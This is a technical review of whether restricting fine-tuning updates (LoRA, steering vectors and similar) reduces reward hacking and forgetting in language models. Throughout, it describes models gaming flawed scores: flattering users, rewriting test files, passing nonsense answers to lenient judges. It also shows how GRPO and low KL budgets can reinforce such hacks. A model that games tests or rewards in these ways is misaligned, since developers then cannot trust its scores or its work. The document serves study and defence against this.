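# Restricting fine-tuning updates as a defense against reward hacking and forgetting

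## Reward hacking, forgetting and the ways to train only part of a model

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large general collection. Developers use it to add a skill, a tone or rules of conduct. The model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers it uses to turn input text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A small update trains far fewer numbers than the model has weights, usually by freezing the original weights and training a compact addition to them or to the intermediate values the model computes.

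Researchers first used small updates largely to save memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) noted in *LoRA* that full fine-tuning of GPT-3 produces a new set of 175 billion weights for every task, and their method shrank the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. Small updates also interest researchers for safety reasons, because an update that can change a model only slightly may be less able to cause reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flawed score, or forgetting, in which it loses abilities it had.

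### Learning from examples and learning from a score

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, each paired with a prompt. For each token of an answer, training adjusts the model's trainable parameters to raise the log probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Whoever assembles the data therefore decides in advance, token by token, what a good answer is.

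Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers that it writes itself. A scorer gives each answer a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two common kinds of scorer. One is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The other is an automatic checker, such as a program that runs tests on code or compares a final number with the known solution.

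*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now a common RL algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the group's average serves as the estimate of expected reward, GRPO doesn't need a second network to produce one.

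### Reward hacking and overoptimization

The score used in training is rarely what developers care about. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what developers want and which nobody observes directly, from the proxy reward, which people build from human ratings, AI ratings or checking programs. The proxy is flawed wherever it ranks two answers in a different order from the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting these flaws instead of doing the task.

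Flattery is an everyday example of reward hacking. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it agree with users to an extreme degree. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model warmly agreed. Lambert attributes this kind of behavior to preference data, which can give too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy. A model that flatters users then scores well even though it serves them badly.

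Automatic checkers also have flaws, though narrower ones. A test suite checks whether a program passes, and a model with access to the test files may be able to rewrite them. Training with GRPO can quickly reinforce such tampering. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task, seven honest attempts fail (reward 0), and one passes by tampering with the tests (reward 1). The group's average reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.33, so the tampering gets an advantage of roughly +2.6 and each honest failure gets roughly −0.4.

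Reward hacking tends to increase as training goes on. At first the proxy and the true reward usually rise together, because the easiest way to score better is to answer better. Later the model produces kinds of answers that were rare in the data used to build the scorer, and on these the score no longer tracks quality. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of quality.

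### Forgetting and KL divergence

Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, measured on tasks outside the new training data. For example, a model trained on many Python programs may write better code but become worse at choosing a plausible ending for a short description of an everyday event. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested this ability, along with resolving ambiguous pronouns and answering grade-school science questions. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, measured how much worse the tuned model predicts ordinary encyclopedia text. These two kinds of measurement can disagree, because a model can become slightly worse at predicting all text without failing any particular question, or lose one skill that hardly affects its average over encyclopedia articles.

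Researchers also want a measure of how far a model has moved, whatever the effect on its abilities. KL divergence compares the tuned model's output probabilities, P, with the starting model's, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all possible outputs x.

If the two models give identical probabilities, the KL divergence is zero. If the starting model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each and the tuned model gives "yes" 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. With the tuned model first, as here, the divergence grows especially large when the tuned model gives high probability to answers that were very unlikely under the starting model. Many RL set-ups subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage departures from the starting behavior. This KL penalty is the standard guard against overoptimization, so a restriction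 on the update needs to provide some benefit that the penalty doesn't.

KL divergence measures how much a model's outputs change on the prompts tested. A small change to sensitive weights can alter those outputs much more than a large change to other weights.

### The main kinds of small update

**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation starts from the fact that most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Hu and colleagues freeze W and add the product of two thin matrices:

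W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then A is r × k and B is d × r, with r much smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns them back into an output of full width. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the update can act. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model starts out unchanged. A constant factor, α/r, scales BA. After training, one can add this scaled product to W permanently, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before.

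The rank r controls how tightly LoRA restricts the update. When r equals the full rank of W, BA can be any matrix of the right shape, and LoRA on all the matrices has roughly the expressive power of full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used low ranks because they hypothesized that the change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank" even though W itself does not. They attached adapters only to the attention part of the model, where each token draws information from earlier ones. Biderman and colleagues describe adapting all the main matrices as later best practice.

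**Prefix tuning and soft prompts.** These methods leave every weight alone and train extra context. Written instructions can steer a model, but they have to consist of real words. A soft prompt drops that requirement: as *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey, explains, its vectors need not be the embedding (the internal code) of any word. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, went further and trained vectors at every layer of the model. Write h(i) for the model's internal state at position i. Then

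h(i) = P(i) if position i belongs to the prefix, and h(i) = LM(z(i), h(<i)) otherwise,

where P holds the trained vectors, z(i) is the actual token, h(<i) stands for the states at all earlier positions, and LM is the frozen model's usual computation. In practice the prefix consists of extra keys and values for the attention mechanism, which uses keys to decide where to look and values to decide what to take from there. Later tokens can attend to the prefix as if it were text.

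**Steering vectors.** Between layers, a model carries a list of numbers for each token, its activation h. A steering vector s is a fixed list of the same length that one adds at a chosen layer:

h + s

There are two main ways to get the vector s. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) computes it without gradient training. A model answers prompts that bring out a trait and prompts that suppress it, and the method averages the activations in each set and subtracts one average from the other. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, instead start s at zero and train it by RL while all the weights stay fixed. Only the second method is fine-tuning in the ordinary sense, and only its vector can pick up a flaw in a reward directly.

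A steering vector s is the same for every input, which makes it less expressive than even the smallest LoRA adapter. If s is added to an activation h and the next step multiplies by W, the result is W(h + s) = Wh + Ws, so the vector has only added a constant. A rank-1 adapter adds b(a·x), where a and b are trained vectors and x is the layer's input. The direction b is the same for every input, but its strength depends on a·x, so the adapter can change the layer's output for some inputs and leave others unchanged. The steering vector's effect on the model's final output still varies with the input because later layers are nonlinear.

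**Dictionary-restricted updates.** A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a long list, many of which people can label with a concept such as "code syntax" or "flattery". The list is the dictionary. With D for the matrix whose columns are those directions, a restricted update has the form

h + Dv

where v assigns an amount to each direction and most of its entries are zero. In the simplest case v has one nonzero entry, and the update is a steering vector along one known direction. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, train a small network that reads the activation and computes v afresh each time, so the amounts depend on the input while the list of directions stays put.

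*ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle approach. It also freezes the weights and edits activations, but it learns which directions to edit during training. It replaces the activation's coordinates along r learned directions with newly computed values and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Counting the trained numbers

Models with around seven billion weights often contain 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Full fine-tuning of one such matrix trains about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank r for the same matrix has 8,192 × r trainable weights.

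| Update | Trained numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of the matrix | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 0.02% |

Over a whole model, the gap in parameter count between LoRA and steering vectors is wider than the table suggests. Biderman and colleagues list seven matrices in each layer of a Llama model that an adapter can attach to, whereas a layer usually gets one steering vector. A LoRA adapter of rank 2,048 would train as many parameters as full fine-tuning of this matrix, but its update could act in only half as many directions. Parameter counts are therefore a rough guide to what an update can express.

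### Count, size and direction

People call an update "small" when it involves training few parameters, stays close to the starting weights, or is limited to a narrow set of directions. These senses are easy to confuse, and a method can restrict an update tightly in one sense but only loosely in the others.

Plain LoRA limits the number of trained values and the rank of the update, but not how far the update can move the weights. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) makes this point by contrasting rank with norm. The Frobenius norm, a common norm for matrices, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A rank-1 update is a column b times a row a, and its norm is the length of b times the length of a. Doubling every entry of b doubles the update, but the rank is still 1 and the number of trained values is still 8,192. A rank-1 update can therefore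 be arbitrarily large.

A low-rank update can have a much larger norm than a full-rank one, as some made-up but plausible numbers show. If the entries of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W have a typical size of 0.02, its norm is about 82. If every entry of a is 1 and every entry of b is 0.2, the rank-1 update changes each weight by 0.2 and has a norm of about 819, ten times that of W. Now suppose full fine-tuning moves each weight up or down at random by 0.0001. That update changes all 16.8 million weights and almost certainly has full rank, but its norm is about 0.41, two thousand times smaller than that of the rank-1 update.

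Some methods cap how far the weights can move. Bini, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *DeLoRA*, observe that in ordinary LoRA the size of each change depends on the learning rate, which sets how big a step training takes. They write BA as a sum of r rank-1 pieces and divide each piece by its own norm. The sum then has a norm of at most r, so multiplying it by λ/r gives an update with a norm of at most λ. (The full method also scales this by the norm of the original weights.) But λ is trainable, so the limit can in principle rise during training. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester object to that and build a version in which the user sets a firm limit.

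Their argument for limiting the norm relies on an approximation. Let Δ be the update to one matrix, x an input that this layer receives on an old task, and g the sensitivity of the old task's loss to the layer's output. For a modest update, the loss on old tasks rises by about the average of g·Δx. Fine-tuning cannot change the old x and g, so keeping Δ small limits the rise in loss.

The same expression shows why the direction of an update matters. If old inputs have no component along the directions that Δ responds to, then Δx is zero and performance on the old task is unchanged, however large the norm of Δ. Even a small update can do harm if it acts on a direction that old tasks use heavily.

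LoRA limits how many directions an update has but lets training choose them, whereas a dictionary fixes the available directions before fine-tuning begins. A dictionary restricts the update only if the update may use few directions at once or if some entries are removed. Otherwise, because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, combinations of them can generally produce any change. Ferrao and colleagues limit the number of directions used at once by adding a penalty that pushes most of v to zero. Restricting the directions does not guarantee a low parameter count. The main matrix of their adapter has one row for every dictionary entry and one column for every dimension of the activation, which makes it larger than a square weight matrix of the same width.

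Orthogonal fine-tuning, one of the six methods that Li and colleagues compare, multiplies W by a rotation or reflection, R, to give WR. This can change which input directions W stretches, but not how much it stretches them. The method's designers hoped this restriction would preserve what the model had already learned.

### Two hypotheses and the need for a matched comparison

Biderman and colleagues report a hypothesis from earlier work that training fewer parameters limits forgetting by keeping the tuned model close to the original. The hypothesis about reward hacking is that a small update has enough capacity to learn a task but not the many specific tricks that exploit a flawed score. This is somewhat plausible, because Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute hacking partly to strong optimization of very flexible models against a crude score, and a restricted update makes the model less flexible.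 But Lambert lists larger models as a possible remedy for overoptimization, because they have more capacity to raise the reward while staying close to their starting behavior. On that view, tight restrictions might make overoptimization worse.

Testing either hypothesis requires a matched comparison, which checks whether a model trained with restricted updates retains more of its old abilities, or hacks less, than an unrestricted model that has learned the new task equally well. Without matching, the restricted model might forget less only because it learned less. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model which changes less will also forget less.

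Suppose a full fine-tuning run passes through three checkpoints, with its score on the new task rising from 40 to 50 to 60 while its score on old tasks falls from 70 to 66 to 60. A LoRA run on the same data ends at 50 on the new task, the same as the full run's second checkpoint. If LoRA scores 66 on old tasks, stopping the full run early would have given the same result. If it scores 69, it offers a better trade-off, and if it scores 63, it offers a worse one. In all three cases LoRA's old-task score is higher than the finished full run's, so comparing only the ends of the two runs will probably make LoRA seem to be the method that causes less forgetting.

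Published comparisons often leave open whether restricted updates reduce forgetting for the same amount of learning. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%. Learning rates can also confound comparisons because, as *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) points out, lowering the learning rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less. A fair test therefore needs to plot learning against forgetting for each method across several training lengths and learning rates. Such tests are uncommon. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced small-update methods and found only 25 that clearly matched all the relevant conditions, such as data, adapted matrices and number of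 trained parameters. Seven clearly used held-out data to choose the learning rate separately for each method from at least three candidates. Most of the rest did not give enough information to tell.

Matching restricted and unrestricted models takes more care when studying reward hacking, because the score used to track learning is the proxy reward, which the model may be exploiting. Matching them by training time is inadequate because a restricted model that learns slowly may show little hacking only because it is still at the early stage where proxy and true reward rise together. Researchers can instead compare the true reward of models with the same proxy reward, or compare how often models that are equally good at the real task exploit the scorer. Both comparisons require a trustworthy measure of the true reward, which researchers can arrange in an experiment but developers often lack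 in practice. When developers lack one, a restriction that merely stops the model early has some value, though a shorter run or a lower learning rate might have the same effect.

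## Theory: why a small update might limit reward hacking, and why it might not

The argument for using small updates against reward hacking is that a small update keeps the tuned model close to the starting model, and that a model that stays close hacks less. Experiments on overoptimization give the second claim some support. The theory behind the first claim is much weaker, and some hacks need so little change that a model can learn them even under a very tight limit on trained parameters.

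### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its "gold" score as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and then used RL to raise a language model's score from one of the proxies. They could therefore track both the proxy and the true reward throughout training.

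Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. After trying several formulas, Gao and colleagues settled on this one for the true reward under RL:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting model. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises with distance, and β sets how quickly flaws in the proxy reduce that gain. The formula is an empirical fit with no theoretical derivation. It probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

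The slope elsewhere is R′(d) = α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d* = e^(α/β − 1), where R(d*) = βd*.

The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β. That distance is e times d*, so the KL divergence there is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in graphs, so the values α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 are illustrative. With these values, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats, the unit used when KL divergence is calculated with natural logarithms.

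| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

With these numbers, stopping too early does much less harm than drifting too far. A model that stops at 4 nats already has four-fifths of the best possible gain, while one that drifts to 148 nats has lost all of its gain.

To improve on early stopping, a restriction on the update would have to change α or β so that the model earns more true reward at the same distance.

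When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty just made the model settle earlier. They compare this to early stopping. The penalty also let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence with no measurable gain in true reward, which widened the gap between the two. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Still, if low rank works as a built-in KL penalty, this is a reason to expect it to work no better than early stopping.

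Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. They had thought a larger model might overoptimize faster. The larger model gained less because it started from a higher score, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. This counts somewhat against the idea that more flexible models hack more, though the experiment covered only two sizes and varied the size of the model rather than the size of the update.

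Proxy quality, by contrast, clearly changed the curve. As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly while α stayed nearly constant. In the illustrative case, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the best gain from 0.90 to 1.55.

Overoptimization can happen without training, because selecting among the starting model's own answers can be enough to exploit a proxy's flaws. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The weights don't change, but as n grows the true reward again rises and then falls, this time following d(α − βd). On a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results on single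 questions are noisy, but the averages follow the same pattern. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

### Whether staying close is enough

How much drift is safe depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget K and a reward model trained on M comparisons, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

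σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra drift cannot raise this ceiling, and the model risks overoptimizing. If p is 0.1, then 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 9.9 nats, and a million support about 12.2. A law of this form fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward. A developer who fixes a LoRA rank without regard to the preference data has no reason to expect that it will stop the model near the right point.

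A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. Suppose the starting model gives some absurd answer once in a million tries, and a faulty reward model scores that answer at 10,000 while ordinary answers score about 0. Training that makes the answer appear once in a thousand tries adds about 10 to the average proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, while the true reward hardly changes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy's scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a huge score shrinks more slowly than exponentially with its size.

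This is probably not the usual situation. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. An adversarial search found high-scoring token sequences, but using the best of them 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 rules out the extreme case because no answer can earn a huge score, but it can still reward wrong answers.

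### From low rank to low KL divergence

A different argument is needed to connect the size of an update to KL divergence in the first place. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derive an upper bound on KL divergence that grows with LoRA rank. Their mathematical model has one layer with frozen weights W₀ and an adapter BA. It turns an input x into d raw scores, called logits:

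z = (W₀ + BA)x

A sigmoid function converts each logit into a probability. Training uses plain gradient descent on labeled examples, so the theorem concerns supervised classification, although the experiments use RL.

Suppose training changes A from A₀ to A₀ + ΔA, and B from B₀ to B₀ + ΔB. Leaving out the product of the two changes, which is small early in training, the logits change by

Δz = B₀ΔAx + ΔBA₀x.

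Rottman and colleagues then limit the size of each term. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖, is the most it can stretch any vector. For a matrix of rank r, the Frobenius norm is at most √r times the spectral norm. A typical input with k entries has length √k. No logit can therefore change by more than

μ(r) = √(rk) · (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖).

Limiting how much the logits change also limits the KL divergence. To a first approximation, a log probability changes by no more than its logit does, and if every log probability changes by at most μ, the KL divergence is at most μe^μ.

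The last step replaces the norms with quantities known in advance. Random matrices with entries of typical size 1 have spectral norms of about √r + √k for A₀ and √d + √r for B₀. A standard inequality limits how fast the two matrices can grow during training. The result is that, with high probability and up to smaller terms,

KL ≤ CSe^(CS), where S = (2√r + √d + √k)² and C = η√k · Gt(1 + η√k · G)^t.

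Here η is the learning rate, G is a limit on the size of the gradients, and t is the number of training steps.

Rank has little effect on this bound. For a matrix with d = k = 4,096, S is 130² = 16,900 at rank 1 and 144² = 20,736 at rank 64, so training 64 times as many parameters raises S by only 23%. At full rank S is 65,536, less than four times its value at rank 1. The number of training steps matters far more. C grows exponentially with t, so the bound sets no lasting limit on how far a low-rank adapter can move a model.

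The intermediate quantity μ(r) includes a factor of √r that can be avoided, although Rottman and colleagues identify it as the key to the mechanism. The factor makes μ(r) seem to depend more strongly on rank, since √r grows eightfold between rank 1 and rank 64. But the spectral norm already limits how much a matrix can stretch a vector, so the length of ΔBA₀x is at most ‖ΔB‖‖A₀‖‖x‖, with no √r. The final formula doesn't contain √r either.

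The assumption about the starting values is also unrealistic. LoRA usually starts B at zero, whereas the theorem takes B to be random with entries of typical size 1. Setting B₀ to zero removes √d + √r from the sum and makes S about four times smaller, but S still increases by 23%, from 4,225 at rank 1 to 5,184 at rank 64.

A more serious problem is that the same reasoning gives a tighter limit for full fine-tuning than for LoRA, a comparison the paper does not make. In the one-layer model, each full update adds −η times the gradient times the input, so after t steps no logit has changed by more than ηGtk, which is 4,096 · ηGt. The corresponding limit for a rank-1 adapter, CS, is at least 64 × 16,900 · ηGt, more than 260 times larger. Because these are only upper limits, they do not show that LoRA moves the model further than full fine-tuning does, but the theorem gives no reason to think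 that LoRA moves it less.

Rottman and colleagues present the theorem as a source of intuition. They note that later layers of a real model can amplify a small early change, that practical training uses a different optimizer, and that the bound becomes uninformative once the model has drifted far.

### What the GRPO runs measured

The experiments by Rottman and colleagues are more informative than the bound. The team trained three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B) with GRPO on grade-school math problems for 300 steps, using six LoRA ranks from 4 to 128, each with and without a KL penalty. In all three models, KL divergence rose with rank, and ranks of 64 or more produced roughly ten times the divergence of ranks up to 16.

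The theorem cannot explain a rise of that size. S grows by only 12% between ranks 16 and 64. For the bound to grow tenfold, CS would have to be about 18, and the bound would then exceed a billion nats, whereas the measured values were around 1 nat or less.

Dropping the KL penalty changed accuracy on the grade-school problems, averaged over ranks, by only −0.04 percentage points for Qwen, +0.20 for Llama and +1.49 for Gemma. In the Gemma runs without a penalty, accuracy rose at every step up in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128, and the runs that stayed closest to the starting model had also learned the least. The higher-rank adapters may simply have trained faster, because all ranks used the same learning rate and a higher-rank adapter has more entries whose small changes can add up. Rottman and colleagues did not compare KL divergence between runs that had reached equal accuracy,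 and they trained each configuration only once.

One experiment compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Gemma. With or without a penalty, the rank-16 adapter's KL divergence stayed at about a tenth of that of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning ended with a training reward of 3.0 with the penalty and zero without it, while LoRA finished just below 4.0 either way. This is evidence that LoRA made training more stable at that learning rate, though a lower rate might have prevented the collapse in full fine-tuning. It isn't evidence about hacking, because a model that hacks raises its training reward, and here the training reward collapsed. The experiment also had no separate measure of true reward that could have exposed a hack.

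### A hack that needs one parameter

Consider a model that already hacks in 1% of its answers. Group all possible answers into hacks and everything else. The logit of hacking is the logarithm of its odds, ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. Now let training adjust a single number, s, which it adds to that logit. With s = 7 the logit becomes 2.4, and the probability of hacking is

1/(1 + e^(−2.4)) ≈ 0.92.

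The KL divergence is 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.01) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.99), or about 3.9 nats. The full distribution over answers has the same KL divergence as long as the shift doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group. On the illustrative overoptimization curve, the peak is at a KL divergence well above 3.9 nats. The model now hacks in nine answers out of ten, but a developer watching only KL divergence would see nothing alarming.

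The example assumes that one direction inside the model controls whether it hacks. This is plausible for traits such as answer length or flattery, because steering vectors can already increase or decrease them. Gao and colleagues note more generally that very small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

An ordinary KL penalty would not prevent this hack either. If training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence (β here is the penalty strength, not the β of the curve), the best possible model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β). When hacks earn 1 and everything else earns 0, the logit of hacking shifts by 1/β. Rottman and colleagues used β = 0.05, which would allow a shift of 20 if it applied to the divergence over whole answers. Keeping a hack that starts at 1% below one half would take a β above 0.22, but a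 penalty that strong would hold back an honest skill that starts at 1% just as much. A limit on the number of trained parameters also restrains behavior regardless of whether it is good or bad.

A rarer hack does not take more parameters to learn, but a training run is less likely to find it, because RL can only reinforce behavior that the model produces. If the model starts out hacking once in a million answers, raising the log-odds of hacking by about 16 still brings the rate to 92%, at a KL divergence of around 12 nats from the starting model. But a run that samples 256 answers per step sees about 2.6 hacks per step at a rate of 1%, and only one in about 3,900 steps at a rate of one in a million.

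In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against language models acting as judges, some of which accept nonsense such as a lone opening brace as a correct answer to a math problem. Before RL, they planted 14 kinds of nonsense in the model's fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of examples. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind with the highest product took hold first. Without planting, the model almost never produced these answers, and exploitation did not appear within 300 steps. Neither the production rate nor the acceptance rate depends on how many parameters RL will train.

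*Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), reports a close parallel to the jump from 1% to 92%. Models solve arithmetic puzzles by editing code, and they can cheat by rewriting the test or the puzzle. When Khalifa and colleagues applied RL directly, only two of eight models learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and applied RL again. Cheating started near zero, but in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B it rose to 80–90% during training and passed 96% in the final evaluation. In Llama-3.1-8B it stayed near zero, so a small initial tendency does not always grow.

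*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs on coding tasks and found that the initial rate of hacking does not by itself determine when hacking takes over. The order of the training problems, the number of answers sampled per problem and the learning rate also affect the timing, and a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach a hacking rate of one half. A small update that slows learning could therefore delay a hack past the end of a run, as a lower learning rate might.

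### Which hacks a capacity limit could block

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that preventing hacking requires limiting either the available behaviors or the optimization. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behavior raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that if a model may adopt any behavior, including random mixtures, every proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant, or the proxy ranks all behaviors exactly as the true reward does. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of distinct behaviors, and sometimes exist for infinite but restricted sets.

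Their example of a cleaning robot shows why the choice of restriction matters. The owner values three clean rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. The proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. The same proxy would be safe if the robot's only options were to clean nothing, the attic, or the whole house. The restriction works because it removes particular behaviors, and limiting LoRA rank does not target behaviors this way. A low-rank adapter still has continuously adjustable parameters and can represent infinitely many behaviors. The theorem does not establish whether these include hacks.

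These results don't establish which hacks a capacity limit could block, so any answer is an inference. Whether a limit could block a given hack may depend on how much new information the hack requires. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Its measure adds up the model's prediction loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtracts the finished model's expected loss on the same number of new examples. The difference, in bits, is the amount of information absorbed in training that helps on new examples. Dividing it by the number of trained parameters gives a way to judge whether a small update is running out of capacity.

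Making an existing behavior more common takes very little information. An answer with a probability of 1% takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, to encode, and one with a probability of 92% takes about 0.1 bits. Even if the model needed 20 examples to make this change, the total would be at most about 130 bits. A capacity limit is therefore unlikely to block longer answers, confident formatting or flattery, because the starting model already produces them and probably only has to do so more often. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate how a proxy fails. Longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores beyond the point where length helps.

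A memorized answer key is the opposite case. If each question has a thousand possible answers and the model has no information about which is right, storing each answer takes about 10 bits, so a key to 1,000 unrelated questions takes about 10,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues' measure would be near zero for such a key because memorizing it does not help with new questions, so the relevant amount here is the length of the key itself. A steering vector is poorly suited to storing a key because it adds the same numbers for every question. RL would also teach a key slowly because each score carries little information.

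With LoRA, however, an answer key would have to be large before capacity became an obstacle. If we roughly assume that an adapter can store one bit per trained parameter, a rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could store about 800 answers. Rank-1 adapters on seven such matrices in each of 32 layers could store about 180,000. Adapters usually have higher ranks and could store many times more.

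How much information a model must learn to carry out a given hack also depends on what it already knows. Learning to rewrite a test file takes little if the model has seen it done, as in *Countdown-Code*, and perhaps much more if the model must discover an unfamiliar sequence of commands. If an answer key is in a readable file, the model only has to learn to open the file, not memorize the answers.

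A tight limit might steer a model toward simple hacks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, and finds that Gao and colleagues' formula fits them too. It also finds that smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Limiting the number of trained parameters may work differently from limiting model size or KL divergence. If the same pattern holds, though, a small update would keep the model from learning elaborate exploits but would still let it learn simple ones, such as writing longer answers.

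## Supervised training experiments: what LoRA learns less of and forgets less of

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data already contain the answers, so the model has no score to exploit and experiments can't test whether small updates reduce hacking. They are still useful for studying forgetting. The score on the new task is a trustworthy measure of learning, so forgetting can be compared between models that learned the task equally well. The experiments also show what kinds of content small updates have trouble learning, which might include some hacks.

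### Code and mathematics on Llama 2

Most later work on this question responds to Biderman and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using two methods for each. In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or web pages with mathematical content. In instruction tuning, it learned from questions paired with answers, making up to 16 passes through a set of 73 million tokens for programming or 103 million for math.

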